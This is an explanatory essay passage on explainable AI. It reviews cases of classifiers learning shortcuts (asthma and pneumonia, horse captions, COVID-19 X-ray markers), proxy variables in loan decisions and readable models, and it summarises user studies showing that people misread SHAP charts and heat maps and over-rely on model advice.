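In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 at ranking patients who died above survivors, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs.

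The team also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the pattern to decide whom to treat at home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

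The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule, although nobody had seen it in them. They knew several ways to correct that rule, but they worried more about similar patterns that they couldn't see, perhaps one for pregnant women. They therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few heat maps for pairs of inputs. The plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but left that for further investigation. The heart rate curve revealed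 that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120, apparently because the records used zero for "normal".

The usual experiments would not have confirmed the asthma problem; someone had to know how doctors treated asthma patients. Changing the asthma input shows only that the model's estimate falls, which is already clear from the plot. Data from another hospital would contain the same pattern if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

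Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on the model's purpose. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the unrepaired model was correct for a health insurer but needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

### Horses with captions

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were accurate, but for some horse pictures, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the map for the other classifier, an older type that uses Fisher vectors, highlighted the lower left corner, where a small caption named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a caption. The paper's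 title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

The researchers then cut out the caption, which greatly weakened the older classifier's answer of "horse" but barely changed the neural network's answer. When they pasted the caption onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

These alterations are stronger evidence than the heat map, because the Ferrari test would be convincing even if the heat map had been wrong. In their watermark experiments, Clark and colleagues tested the same heat map method with the settings from the horse study, and it highlighted watermarks even for networks whose training data contained none.

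Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their software calculates a heat map for every picture in a category and groups the maps by similarity. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, captions on upright pictures, captions on wide pictures, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. A person still had to decide which of these were legitimate clues.

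The grouping also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network needed square pictures, so software filled in strips along the edges. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the strips differently strongly changed the network's output.

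*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) offers another way to summarise many maps. The method divides each picture into meaningful regions and tabulates how much influence each kind of region has. In one test, this revealed that a model relied on shortcuts that barely affected its accuracy.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. It did well on held-out X-rays from the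 same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture, arrows that appeared only in the positive collection, and the markers radiographers use to show left and right, which differed in style between sources. When the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the marker more common in positive X-rays raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size as a control had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the picture also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between sources.

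DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the poor results in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

Testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works on that data. For example, the Spanish positive and negative X-rays had the same positioning difference. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the model's performance came from signs of disease. This is an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared on the Spanish X-rays, but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

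Covering the lungs in the X-rays is a cruder test. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes work by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 models performed just as well with the lungs covered, so they must have been using something other than the lungs. Another option is to check the data before building a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one specific flaw, such as a difference in sharpness. If one of them can separate positive from negative X-rays, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

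### Defects that disappear when a picture improves

In a more recent case, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied software that inspects manufactured goods by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless products (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; journal version 2025). The software worked well for bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

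The heat maps mostly marked the real defects, but they also marked some of the background. The team separated each map into coarse and fine detail and found that the background's influence came mainly from very fine detail. They suspected that the detector relied on specks left by the simple method used to shrink the photographs. When they switched to a better method that smooths out such specks, the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. A factory that improved its image processing could therefore let more faulty goods through. The test used a public dataset, so it doesn't show that any factory has had this problem.

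The evidence is less clear for Alzheimer's disease. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on brain scans from 159 patients and 201 healthy people. Accuracy was 71% on scans of the whole head and 82% after software had removed the skull. The heat maps concentrated on the outline of the brain. The researchers then removed the contrast between grey and white matter by turning every point in the scans black or white. New networks trained on these images reached 78% to 82% accuracy on scans without the skull.

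Tinauer and colleagues call the outline a shortcut that the skull-removing software introduced. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline also contains real medical information. The new networks show that shape is enough to reach this accuracy, but the original network may have used other information. A better test would alter the outline in scans given to the original network.

### When people don't know what to look for

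In all these successes, skilled researchers spent a long time looking for faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether displays help people who don't know what the fault is in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted three shortcuts in training pictures: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. In one dataset, for example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag. They called a model faulty if adding the shortcut to other pictures changed its answer to the category linked to that shortcut more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

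They compared the heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. With dog pictures, the four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound model, which didn't rely on the tag. With hand X-rays, the gap was wider, at 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Pictures without the tag gave little warning that a model relied on it, so an investigator has to examine cases that contain the shortcut.

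The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
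|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores show how much a model depends on an idea that the investigator names in advance, such as "tag". Only people given both these scores and a warning clearly rejected the faulty model. Heat maps may have helped a little, since people without a warning rated the faulty model 3 with heat maps and 4 without. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who gives that rating might well allow the model to be used.

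Follow-up work has tested parts of this result. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, but it proposes a way to score explanations and does not show that people would notice the shortcuts. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that heat maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models. That study was small, and the fault was mislabelled training data, not a shortcut. The experiments by Clark and colleagues support the finding about false alarms but had no human participants.

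Some faults don't show up as a strange location on a heat map. *Mask of Truth* warns that a model checking eye photographs for signs of glaucoma may focus on the correct area but use the wrong property of it. Editing the image can help reveal such faults. *RoentMod* adds signs of one disease to a healthy X-ray and measures how a model's estimates for each disease change. If the estimate also rises for a disease that the edit didn't add, the model may be treating one disease as a sign of another.

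### Proxy variables

A proxy variable is an input that stands in for something else, so a model can treat two groups very differently without using group membership. Suppose a bank approves every applicant from certain postcodes and refuses everyone else. If 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A live in those postcodes, and 200 of 1,000 from group B do, the bank approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

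| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |
| Attribution for group membership | 0 | 0 |
| Average attribution for postcode | +30 points | −30 points |

The base value is the overall approval rate, 50%. The postcode contributes +50 points for each approved applicant and −50 for each refused one. In group A, where 80% of applicants are approved, its average contribution is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = +30 points. Interventional SHAP and permutation importance both give group membership a value of zero, and its effect curve is flat. All three results are correct, because changing an applicant's group would not change the decision.

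The people who noticed sex bias in the loan displays could look at a bar for sex. This display has no bar for "group", so an auditor who looked only for one would conclude that the bank treats both groups alike. The fault appears only when the auditor separates the results by group. The average attributions for postcode then differ by 60 points, exactly the gap in approval rates, because attributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value. The attributions therefore show which input accounts for the gap, which is useful in a model with 30 inputs.

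Observational SHAP gives some credit to group membership, as it did to body mass index in the model of deaths. An approved applicant from group A gets +15 points for group and +35 for postcode, while one from group B gets −15 and +65. A reader could take these values to mean that the model uses group membership. Comparing approval rates avoids that confusion, provided the bank knows each applicant's group.

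Deleting the postcode may not close the gap if another input, such as the applicant's branch, carries the same information. The bank should recalculate the approval rates after each change like this.

### Models that people can read directly

The pneumonia model had an advantage over the image classifiers: its plots were the model itself. In symbols, it calculates

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

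where $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is the curve for one input and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. To make a prediction, the software reads the patient's value off every plot and adds up the results. There is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. A doctor who thinks the asthma plot is dangerous can set it to zero or redraw it, and the model changes accordingly. Redrawing a SHAP chart would change only the picture.

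In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model in every case could replace it completely, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate on tables of meaningful inputs, because when many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

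Her point about mismatches applies most directly to LIME, which imitates a model with a simpler one. SHAP values can be exactly right, but they don't show how changing an input would change the decision, which may be just as bad for someone refused a loan.

A model can be readable without losing accuracy, contrary to the usual objection. In the pneumonia study, the readable model scored 0.858, ahead of two methods that combine many trees, which scored 0.846 and 0.849. When Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model practically tied with the better of those methods. But it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can check the few that matter most for one patient, but nobody is likely to read them all, so faults can go unnoticed even when every part of a model is readable.

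Interactions between inputs make faults harder to find, because a reader has to combine an input's curve with several heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces the heat maps with extra curves that apply under stated conditions. In its model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

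To find the conditions, the software trains an accurate model that people can't read. It then draws individual effect curves like those in an ICE plot, and uses simple conditions to split the cases into groups with more similar curves. Finally, it fits one curve for each group to the original data. The unreadable model makes no predictions after this.

In the loan model that refused the woman, debts above 40% of income could add 16 points to the risk for people who had missed a payment and 8 for everyone else. The plot for missed payments would show an effect of 16 points, but removing the woman's missed payment would lower her risk by 24, because she would also move to the lower debt curve. The method marks such hidden jumps with a dotted line and an arrow, so readers know that the curve alone doesn't show the full change.

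The researchers compared these models with others on 24 datasets, counting small differences as ties.

| Compared with | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve per input | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Curves plus heat maps for pairs | 1 | 12 | 11 |

The new models were less accurate than XGBoost on 15 of the 24 datasets. They typically closed about a third of the gap between a model with one curve per input and XGBoost. The objection about accuracy therefore still partly holds for tabular data, although the size of the difference depends on the data. A bank can measure it by fitting both kinds of model to its own records.

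In a reading test, 25 people answered only 54% of questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with a main curve and heat maps. The researchers didn't balance the order of the displays, so practice may explain some of the difference. A readable model can also be unfair. The postcode rule is one sentence long, but its 60-point gap is visible only when someone compares the groups.

Rudin's advice is harder to follow for images and text. A curve for one pixel would mean little, because the same pixel can show a horse's ear in one photograph and the sky in another. Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. People can inspect these comparisons, but they may still have to work out which property made two parts match. The 2026 work on conditional curves covers only tabular data, and no directly readable model writes text nearly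 as well as current language models. Developers of those systems still need heat maps, attribution graphs and experiments that alter the input.

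## How readers understand the displays and how their decisions change

Suppose researchers show a loan officer the bar chart for the refused woman. They could ask whether the chart is clear and helpful to learn whether the officer likes it. They could ask whether her income counted for or against her to test the officer's understanding. They could record whether the officer goes along with the refusal to measure acceptance of the model's advice. To find out whether the officer decides correctly, they would have to use the cases of past borrowers and compare the officer's decisions with whether those borrowers repaid.

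A display that does well on one of these outcomes may do badly on another. If the model is wrong about a borrower, a chart that persuades the officer to agree with it increases acceptance but causes a mistake. Researchers call this over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting the model's output when it is right.

### Liking a display

People's ratings depend heavily on how a display presents its numbers. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But some explanations were text and others were charts, and after the researchers accounted for this, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. People apparently preferred text to charts, whichever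 method produced the numbers.

In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians similarly rated explanations as clearer when a language model had put the SHAP results into plain language (8.09 on average) than when they saw the technical results (6.39). The paper says that the plain-language version helped clinicians grasp the causal reasoning behind the predictions, but clarity ratings can't show that it did. A fluent paragraph could just as easily lead a doctor to mistake an influence on the model for a cause of the disease.

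### What data scientists understand

Data scientists use these charts more than anyone, and they often misread them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had SHAP charts, while the others had a readable model made of separate curves, like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records.

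The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as poorly designed software might do when ages are missing. The charts then showed a spike at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others wrote that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and, without knowing why, concluded that this made sense. Only one person noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or doubt as finding one. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

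Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Asked what the score axis meant on a chart of one decision, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% gave a partly accurate answer, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. For the global chart, 1.9% gave an accurate answer. One person in the first study admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason.

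About half of the people in the survey saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the people who saw the real charts did. Overall, roughly two thirds of respondents gave a favourable rating. People with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to be more cautious.

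Experts don't always answer questions about the charts better than novices. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, asked 12 experts and 11 novices to explore Titanic passenger data with SHAP charts, then gave them ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The novices answered 80.9% correctly and the experts 74.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to working style rather than ability. Novices studied every chart closely and returned to the charts before answering, while experts skimmed them and relied more on their own hypotheses.

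That explanation fits what the researchers observed, but the difference is less than one question out of ten. With groups this small and scores this varied, the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

Novices and experts also made different mistakes. Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data and rarely checked it by other means. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive, when the opposite was true. Experts did check, but several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model and then used it less, so a chart that correctly reveals a fault can lose an expert's trust.

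### The illusion of understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have found it with bicycles, tides and voting systems. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion in people without technical training.

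Their participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Cells that changed the prediction by at least one percentage point were coloured red or blue according to their SHAP values, and the rest had no colour. Participants could sort the table, load other requests and test invented ones. Forty people did this with a researcher present, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

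| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering questions about it | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online group, the average rating rose after people saw the SHAP explanations, then fell below its original level after they saw their test results. Writing an explanation made people noticeably more modest only when a researcher was present. People with a researcher present also spent longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with 7.

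The test had eight questions. In six, people predicted the model's output for an applicant by choosing one of five ranges, and in the other two they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would get 1.86 right on average. The group with a researcher averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned something, but much less than they thought.

The test was demanding, because a SHAP value from one case doesn't show what the model will do in another. Everyone who took the test had seen the SHAP values, so the results can't show how much the values helped. The final fall in the ratings may also partly reflect disappointment with a low score. Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge a display by asking people whether they understand it.

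A clear chart can also lead people to conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk: a chart of overall feature importance, a map of how two inputs jointly affect the prediction, a counterfactual, and a description of the model's structure. For each one, people judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to the first statement but not to the second, although the second was relevant.

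An importance chart showed how much a diabetes model relied on each measurement overall. One statement for readers to judge was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct response was that readers couldn't tell from the chart, because its bars didn't show whether higher values raised or lowered the risk.

People understood what the map showed 85% of the time and what the importance chart showed 68% of the time, compared with 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for the model's structure. But they were worse at recognising what each of the four left out. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% answered correctly. With importance charts, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't draw one. Collaris and colleagues found the same habit in their house-price experiment.

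Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because test questions usually have a definite answer. But the same thing happens at work, where a customer who asks what to change expects an answer, and a loan officer with only a bar chart may be tempted to read one into it.

### Accepting the model's advice

Researchers often measure acceptance by asking for an answer, showing the model's advice, and asking again. They then calculate the weight of advice:

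$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first answer} - \text{final answer}}{\text{first answer} - \text{model's answer}}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends four, and the surgeon changes the order to three. The weight of advice is (2 − 3) / (2 − 4) = 0.5, because the surgeon moved halfway to the recommendation. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means full agreement with the software. If the patient needs only two units, a value of 1 is the worst of these results, because the surgeon orders two units too many.

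*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the software's advice. The average weight of advice, a measure of acceptance, was 0.50 when they saw the result alone, 0.61 when it came with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 when it came with both SHAP and a written clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose with acceptance.

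The study reports these four outcomes but not whether the final orders were correct, so it shows that a clinical explanation is persuasive, not that it is good for patients. The extra acceptance would have helped patients if the advice was better than the doctors' first decisions and harmed them if it was worse. The effect also varied between specialties. In emergency departments, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and 0.83. In surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.58, which could be due to chance.

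An explanation doesn't always make advice more persuasive. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, or an AI's suggestion with or without a simple display of feature importance. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the display did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also didn't match how much the explanations had influenced them.

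The two studies' results may differ because the explanations were worded differently. The doctors who ordered blood were most persuaded when they read a clinical interpretation, while the intensive care doctors saw only which inputs mattered. The tasks and specialties differed too, so this is only a guess.

### Deciding correctly

The largest test of whether heat maps protect doctors from a bad model is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. It involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged whether each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a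 long-term lung disease).

The trial had four steps:

1. The clinicians assessed two patients without any AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%.
2. They assessed six more patients with a model's predictions. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps over the X-rays.
3. For three of those six patients, the predictions came from a standard model. For the other three, they came from a model that was systematically biased, meaning that it consistently misdiagnosed certain kinds of patient.
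4. They assessed a final patient with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of that loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The data are compatible with no benefit or with a benefit of several points, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave a loss of about 4 points.

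The researchers had made the biased model's fault easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that its heat maps highlighted only areas of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. The team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

One possible reason is that many clinicians didn't know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. This fits the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people clearly rejected a faulty dog classifier only if they were given both a warning and scores for a named concept. The trial also took place online with written cases, and its participants were fairly young. A doctor at a bedside could examine the patient again but would have less time to study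 a heat map.

Doctors can notice that a model's advice is odd without turning to the explanation for help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulations. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. The time they spent looking at an explanation also didn't match how useful they said it was, though looking at an explanation isn't the same as thinking about it.

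### Differences between readers

An average can hide the fact that an explanation makes some people perform worse. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation used heat maps to match parts of the image with similar parts of training images.

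Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop could be due to chance, or to practice, because everyone saw the explanations last. Six people did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Age and clinical experience didn't predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used them to choose which staff should see the explanations.

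Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to become more accurate. The intensive care studies found no link between ratings and behaviour, but they measured influence and attention rather than accuracy. This study had only ten participants, so one or two unusual people could also have produced the pattern.

When the answer is a number, neither the person nor the model is usually exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues therefore count a case as over-reliance if the person moved towards a model estimate that was further from the truth than the person's first estimate. Under-reliance means failing to move towards a better estimate. Everything else counts as appropriate reliance, which made up 65.8% of cases when people saw only the model's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, again a difference that could be due to chance.

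Under this definition, a change that improves the answer can count as over-reliance. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the sonographer first estimates 190 and the model estimates 215. If the sonographer then moves to 200, the case counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger (15 days compared with 10), even though the new answer is exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they are judging whether it was reasonable to follow the model, not whether the answer improved. A study should therefore report errors as well.

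Once participants had explanations, they failed to follow a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one, which means over-reliance wasn't the main problem. The model's average error by itself was 9.4 days, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. But sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye, and doctors doing a task they know well might have more reason to resist the model's advice.

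### How study design affects the results

Reviews of this research can look much more favourable than the trial in JAMA. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. For each outcome, the table counts the results of the studies that measured it directly.

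| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the results are positive, except in the bottom row, which draws on only six studies. One of them found that clinicians followed the model in 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases. Clinicians in the same study preferred SHAP to the other methods in 58% of cases.

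The count gives a study of one clinician the same weight as a study of 118. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of all the studies in the review as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk.

The 23 positive results for decisions may be due to the prediction rather than the heat map. A study that only compares doctors working alone with doctors who have both can't separate the two effects. It also needs a group of doctors who see the prediction without the heat map.

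| Participants and measure | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy on brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| JAMA trial, standard model, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| JAMA trial, biased model, accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Ten clinicians, average error in fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In every row, the prediction had a larger effect than the explanation, whether it helped or harmed. The explanation always improved the result slightly. That may be a small real benefit, but the gains for the neurosurgeons, the sonographers and the clinicians with the biased model were too small to rule out chance. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect on decisions, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction alone.

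*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that 121 participants detected only 10% of infections when they used a standard clinical rule, and about 60% when they had an AI's advice. Some participants saw information about the model's performance instead of an explanation of its reasoning, and they did about as well as those who saw feature contributions or similar cases. The study is good evidence that the AI's advice improved detection, but it gives little reason to attribute the improvement to the explanations.

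Researchers also need to include cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is right about every test case, a display that persuades people to always agree with it will produce perfect scores. If the model is right about 90 of 100 loans, a loan officer who would get 80 right alone can get 90 right by always agreeing with it. A chart can help the officer beat that score only on the 10 loans the model gets wrong, and a test with 20 loans would include about two of those. Several studies in the review found that explanations improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

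In one low-risk study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating real patients. The physicians didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another low-risk study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, and had no significant effect on trust.

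Other kinds of explanation may do better than heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues found that examples and named concepts were more often associated with improved decisions, while attributions mostly improved clinicians' opinions. The best-designed comparison in the review randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, a heat map method, or images altered to change the model's answer. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't medical experts. This evidence doesn't yet justify replacing heat maps in hospitals, but it is a good reason to test alternatives with doctors.

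### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the model's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with about 200 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the AI's suggestion and showing it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked them less, and they mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard. A company that chose its dashboard by asking users which they liked best would therefore probably reject a design that reduces over-reliance.

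Making a decision before seeing the advice is unlikely to be enough on its own to limit the advice's influence. The doctors who ordered blood decided first because the researchers needed their initial decisions to calculate the weight of advice. They still moved about three quarters of the way towards the software's advice when it came with a clinical explanation. The sonographers also gave their own estimates first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show how much deciding first restrained people. Advice may have a stronger effect in hospitals where doctors see it from the start.

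In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, only two studies had positive results for safety, and both tested designs meant to prevent over-reliance. One used "frictional" AI, which makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments, as two lawyers would. The results are promising, but two studies can't show which design works best or whether doctors would tolerate it every day. In one of them, accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.9%.

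A readable model can help developers avoid misreading charts. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who used a readable model answered more questions about the charts correctly than those who used SHAP, and found the task less mentally demanding. They were also more suspicious of the model when the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs. The two groups examined different models of about equal accuracy. However, the readable charts didn't make people significantly less willing to deploy the model.

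Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to cover them, but their experiment didn't test either idea. A bank could test the first with past loans whose outcomes it knows, including many that the model got wrong. Half of its loan officers could see the usual bar chart, and the other half the same chart with a note such as "These bars do not show what would change the decision". The bank could then ask both groups what each applicant should change, and count how many officers correctly answer that they would need to run the model again to find out.

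## Explaining a decision to the person affected and to supervisors

An insurer that uses SHAP could tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This example comes from the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). The explanation is short and free of jargon, but it doesn't show whether her driving history raised or lowered her premium, or by how much.

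### What a percentage leaves out

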